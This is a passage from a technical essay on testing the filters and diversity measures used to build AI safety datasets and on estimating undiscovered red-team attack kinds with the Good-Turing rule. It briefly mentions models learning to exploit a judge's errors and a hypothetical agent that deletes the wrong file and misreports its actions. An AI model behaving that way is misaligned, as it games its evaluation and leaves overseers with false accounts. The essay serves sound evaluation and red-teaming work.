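Encoders, gradients, named categories and judges all make mistakes about which examples differ. A developer relying on one of them needs to find out whether its mistakes matter for the job. Social scientists have a similar problem when they measure things they can't observe directly, such as self-esteem, and they use measurement theory to deal with it. In that theory, a measure has construct validity if it captures what its users intend, and it is reliable if it gives consistent results.

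In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) argued that dataset creators should define diversity, choose something observable to stand for it, and then check the result. They reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their creators presented as more diverse. Only 52.9 percent came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. For 48.5 percent, the creators evaluated the dataset by a model's performance, which can mislead because performance may also rise when a model learns a shortcut.

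Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, applied the argument to diversity measures, which researchers rarely evaluate. They suggest checking that a measure covers the whole concept, agrees with other measures of the same thing, and separates datasets already known to differ. For safety data, the definition of diversity has to mention behaviour, because the statement "these prompts are diverse" is too vague to test. A developer can instead collect prompts that call for different answers and run a filter on them to see whether it merges any.

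A measure also needs discriminant validity, meaning it doesn't mainly track something else, such as topic or length. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) graded 17 influential papers that proposed computational measures of abstract social concepts. Eleven gave full evidence of reliability, but none gave full evidence of discriminant validity, with 11 giving partial evidence and six giving none.

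### Planting pairs with a known answer

One direct test is to add examples whose correct treatment the developer already knows. In an invented example, a developer writes 50 contrast pairs, such as the two requests about unlocking a phone, mixes the 100 prompts into a large pool, and runs a filter that keeps 60 percent of items. If the filter deleted items at random, both members of a pair would survive with probability 0.6² = 0.36, so about 18 pairs would remain complete. If only 4 do, a result that low would occur by random deletion about 5 times in a million, so the filter is removing the distinction between paired prompts.

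Counting the incomplete pairs helps to explain the result:

| Invented result for 50 pairs | Both kept | One kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion, on average | 18 | 24 | 8 |
| Filter A | 4 | 44 | 2 |
| Filter B | 4 | 10 | 36 |

Filter A treats the members of a pair as duplicates and usually keeps only one. Filter B deletes most of the planted prompts, perhaps because the developer wrote them all in the same style and their embeddings lie close together. The developer would need to rewrite the pairs before drawing conclusions about Filter B.

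Keeping 18 complete pairs would still be a poor result, because a filter that detected every distinction would keep all 50. Fifty pairs is also a small sample. Random deletion usually leaves 11 to 25 of them complete, so a filter that leaves 14 may be no worse than chance. With 500 pairs, the usual range is proportionally narrower, at 159 to 201.

A filter could pass this test by merging nothing, so the developer should also plant paraphrase pairs that it ought to merge. The two sets need similar word overlap, for the same reason Frias used a two-by-two design. This is hard to achieve by hand. In Frias's first handwritten collection, two groups that should have matched had average overlaps of 0.72 and 0.52, so Frias generated a new collection with matched overlap. The same flaw later produced two of the study's headline claims, which Frias withdrew after a review. Ordinary software tests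 may not include pairs with similar wording and opposite instructions. Frias found none in the test suites of four components that use similarity thresholds.

The test also works for other uses of diversity measures. For a coverage metric, the developer can add the second member of each contrast pair to one copy of a dataset and paraphrases to another, then see which addition raises the score more. For a novelty reward, the developer can add irrelevant sentences to old attacks and check that they receive almost no reward. An attacker trained on that reward may still learn ways to disguise old attacks that the test didn't include, much as models trained on a judge's verdicts learned to exploit its errors, so the developer also needs to check the trained attacker's output.

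### Checking what the planted pairs miss

Planted pairs test only the distinctions that someone thought of. Reading a random sample of deletions, each beside the item that the filter kept in its place, can reveal others. But if 100 sampled deletions contain no false merge, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, or 12,000 examples if the filter deleted 400,000. Choosing deletions where the two texts differ by a negation, a number or a word such as "must" would probably find more errors per hour, though that sample wouldn't measure the overall error rate. Reading deletions can't reveal false splits, because the filter keeps both examples.

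A second encoder can help readers find suspicious deletions, but agreement between encoders is weak evidence that either is right. Li and colleagues scored 2,000 short comments for gratitude with eight versions of an embedding-based measure, built from the encoders all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-MiniLM-L12-v2. Agreement among the versions was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. But features representing the comments' topics could explain 78 percent of the variation in a gratitude score of this kind. Some of that overlap is probably harmless, because the topic features came from word frequencies and people often express gratitude with the word "thanks", but a measure can still give stable results while mostly tracking topic.

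### Refusing to merge different behaviour

A developer can also restrict what the filter deletes by using a label-aware rule, which merges two examples only if their embeddings are close and their labels match. In preference data, the label could record whether the preferred response helps or refuses. The two phone examples would then stay separate no matter how high their cosine similarity.

How well this protection works depends on how accurate the labels are. Suppose each label is correct 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. The two labels in a contrast pair then differ, as they should, with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so the rule protects about 45 of 50 pairs. The labels of two true duplicates differ with probability 0.095, so the filter keeps some duplicates with contradictory labels. People can review these, since one label must be wrong. The labels also need enough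 detail. For example, "helps" and "refuses" would not separate two medical questions that should both be answered but require different doses.

Evaluation questions often have no preferred response, but the developer can compare how models answer two questions and keep both if the answers differ in a way that matters. The answers should be compared by broad category, such as safe or unsafe, because two answers rarely match word for word. Each question also needs many answers, because models respond partly at random. A few matching answers are weak evidence that two prompts behave alike, since many of Broadwater and Broadwater's prompts passed five times and failed later.

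A safety evaluation also needs a stricter rule for combining repeated answers than the one Yoon and colleagues used. They chose new tests by their distance from those a model had passed, and counted a test as passed if at least half of the model's answers to it were correct. Under that rule, a prompt that drew a dangerous answer 40 percent of the time would pass.

Comparing responses also fails when the model wrongly gives the same answer to two different examples, because the filter can then merge them. Labels for the correct behaviour avoid this, so they are safer than model responses where both are available.

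### Keeping a random sample outside the filter

Before filtering an evaluation set, a developer can set aside a random sample of the candidate prompts and later run it alongside the filtered set. If the sample exposes a kind of failure that the filtered set missed, the filter may have removed the prompts that reveal it. This check doesn't require predicting the filter's mistakes, but someone still has to recognize the failure in the model's answers.

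A random sample of 300 prompts has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of a kind that makes up 1 percent of the pool. For a kind that makes up 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 3 percent. The sample also can't include anything missing from the original pool.

The direct test suggested earlier for preference data can also be used for training data, with a random subset of the same size for comparison.

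### How much remains undiscovered?

A rule from statistics can estimate how often further testing will reveal something new. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing rule is

P(the next find is a new kind) ≈ s/n,

where n is the number of finds and s is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why it works, remove one find at random and ask whether its kind appears among the rest. It doesn't if that kind was seen only once, which happens with probability s/n. Each removed find therefore stands in for the next one.

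Suppose red-teamers have 200 successful attacks (the numbers are again invented). They sort the attacks by broad tactic, and 2 tactics appear only once, so the chance that the next successful attack uses a new tactic is about 1 percent. A colleague sorts the same attacks more finely and finds 18 kinds that appear only once, which gives a 9 percent chance that the next one is a new kind. Both calculations are correct, but they estimate the chances of different events. The estimate would be 0 with every attack in one group and 100 percent with every attack in its own group.

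The estimate is therefore only as meaningful as the definition of "different" it uses. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies similar methods to music, calls defining a "species" convincingly a crucial step. If an encoder groups the examples, its threshold largely determines the estimate, and a new failure that it groups with a familiar one won't be counted as new.

The chance of finding a new kind also depends on whether it is calculated per success or per attempt. If the 200 successes came from 10,000 attempts, the finer grouping gives a 9 percent chance that the next success is a new kind, but only a 0.18 percent chance that the next attempt produces one.

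With 200 finds, the estimate can also be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee that the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For 200 finds and 95 percent confidence, that is 36 percentage points. This is a worst-case limit that holds for any mixture of common and rare kinds, but lowering it to 5 points would take more than 10,000 finds.

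### Uses in testing software and AI

Software testers use the rule in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) defined a species as a path through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed. After 12 hours of testing an image-processing library, 447 paths had appeared exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The tester could then decide whether another day of testing was worthwhile.

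*ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for AI agents, also borrows from ecology. It measures the variety of confirmed vulnerabilities with the Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share in category k. The index is low when a few categories dominate, but it is not designed to detect rare ones. Suppose 200 attacks fall evenly into 20 kinds. The index is 0.95 and the Good-Turing estimate is 0. If instead 182 attacks fall evenly into 14 kinds and the other 18 are each the only one of their kind, the index is 0.94 and the Good-Turing estimate is 9 percent. The index barely changes, although the second set suggests that many more kinds remain to be found.

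Capture-recapture, another method from ecology, uses the overlap between the results of several incomplete searches to estimate how much all of them missed. Theodoro (2026) notes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that researchers have used it to estimate how complete security audits of language models are, and shows in a related setting that such estimates can fail with no warning in the output.

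### When the estimate misleads

The Good-Turing rule assumes that finds are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. An attacker trained during the search breaks this assumption. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that standard estimators substantially understated the remaining risk for fuzzers that use earlier results to choose new inputs. A tester might therefore need to search orders of magnitude longer than the estimate suggested.

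The estimate also fails when the attacker collapses onto one tactic. If it repeats that tactic 200 times, no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0 however many weaknesses the target still has. One remedy is to reserve some attempts for an attacker that doesn't learn, and apply the rule only to what that attacker finds. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan a similar check for software, comparing estimates from guided and purely random fuzzers.

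Even then, the result describes only what that attacker would find. Similarly, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) argue in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that software failures reported by a representative sample of users can be used to estimate how often users will meet new failures, but failures found by an automated tester can't. They call the estimate a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1 percent and the true value averaged 7.7 percent, but the estimate was too low in 43 percent of samples.

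The rule can also overestimate when one test reveals several linked failures. An AI agent might skip a confirmation, delete the wrong file and misreport what it did, all in one run. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives a software example in which the hundredth test reaches a long, unexplored section of code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the rule gives a probability of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper's method instead counts the tests that contain at least one such element, which is 3 of the 100, and gives 0.03. On real software, its median error was a fifth of the standard rule's. Red-teamers could apply the same correction by counting the agent runs that contain a failure seen exactly once, instead of counting those failures individually.

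### What the checks cost

The times in this table are rough guesses for short prompts. Long agent transcripts would take much longer to read.

| Check | Main cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs | About 17 hours to write 50 contrast pairs and 50 paraphrase pairs, at 10 minutes each | All three, with padded old attacks for novelty rewards |
| Reading 100 deletions | Under 2 hours | Training data and evaluations |
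| Second encoder | Computing time for another set of embeddings | Choosing which deletions to read |
| Label-aware merging | Little if labels exist | Training data |
| Response-aware merging | 50,000 answers to run 10,000 prompts five times on one model, plus grading | Evaluations |
| Random sample outside the filter | A few hundred extra prompts for an evaluation, or another training run for training data | Evaluations, and important training datasets |
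| Good-Turing estimate | About 7 hours to sort 200 finds, at 2 minutes each | Attacks and evaluation failures |

For preference data, label-aware merging is the natural first step because the labels often exist already and the rule prevents false merges instead of only detecting them. Planted pairs can then show whether the labels are accurate and detailed enough. A second training run is harder to justify for every change to a filter, but it makes sense before adopting one for a major safety dataset.

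For evaluations, the random sample gives the most information for the effort involved. Response-aware merging is practical when the developer already plans to run every candidate question on several models, but otherwise it can take more work than the filter saves. For attacks, people need to sort at least a sample by tactic, because the Good-Turing estimate means little without a sound grouping. The developer can reuse that sorted sample to check whether a novelty reward goes to new tactics or to new wording.
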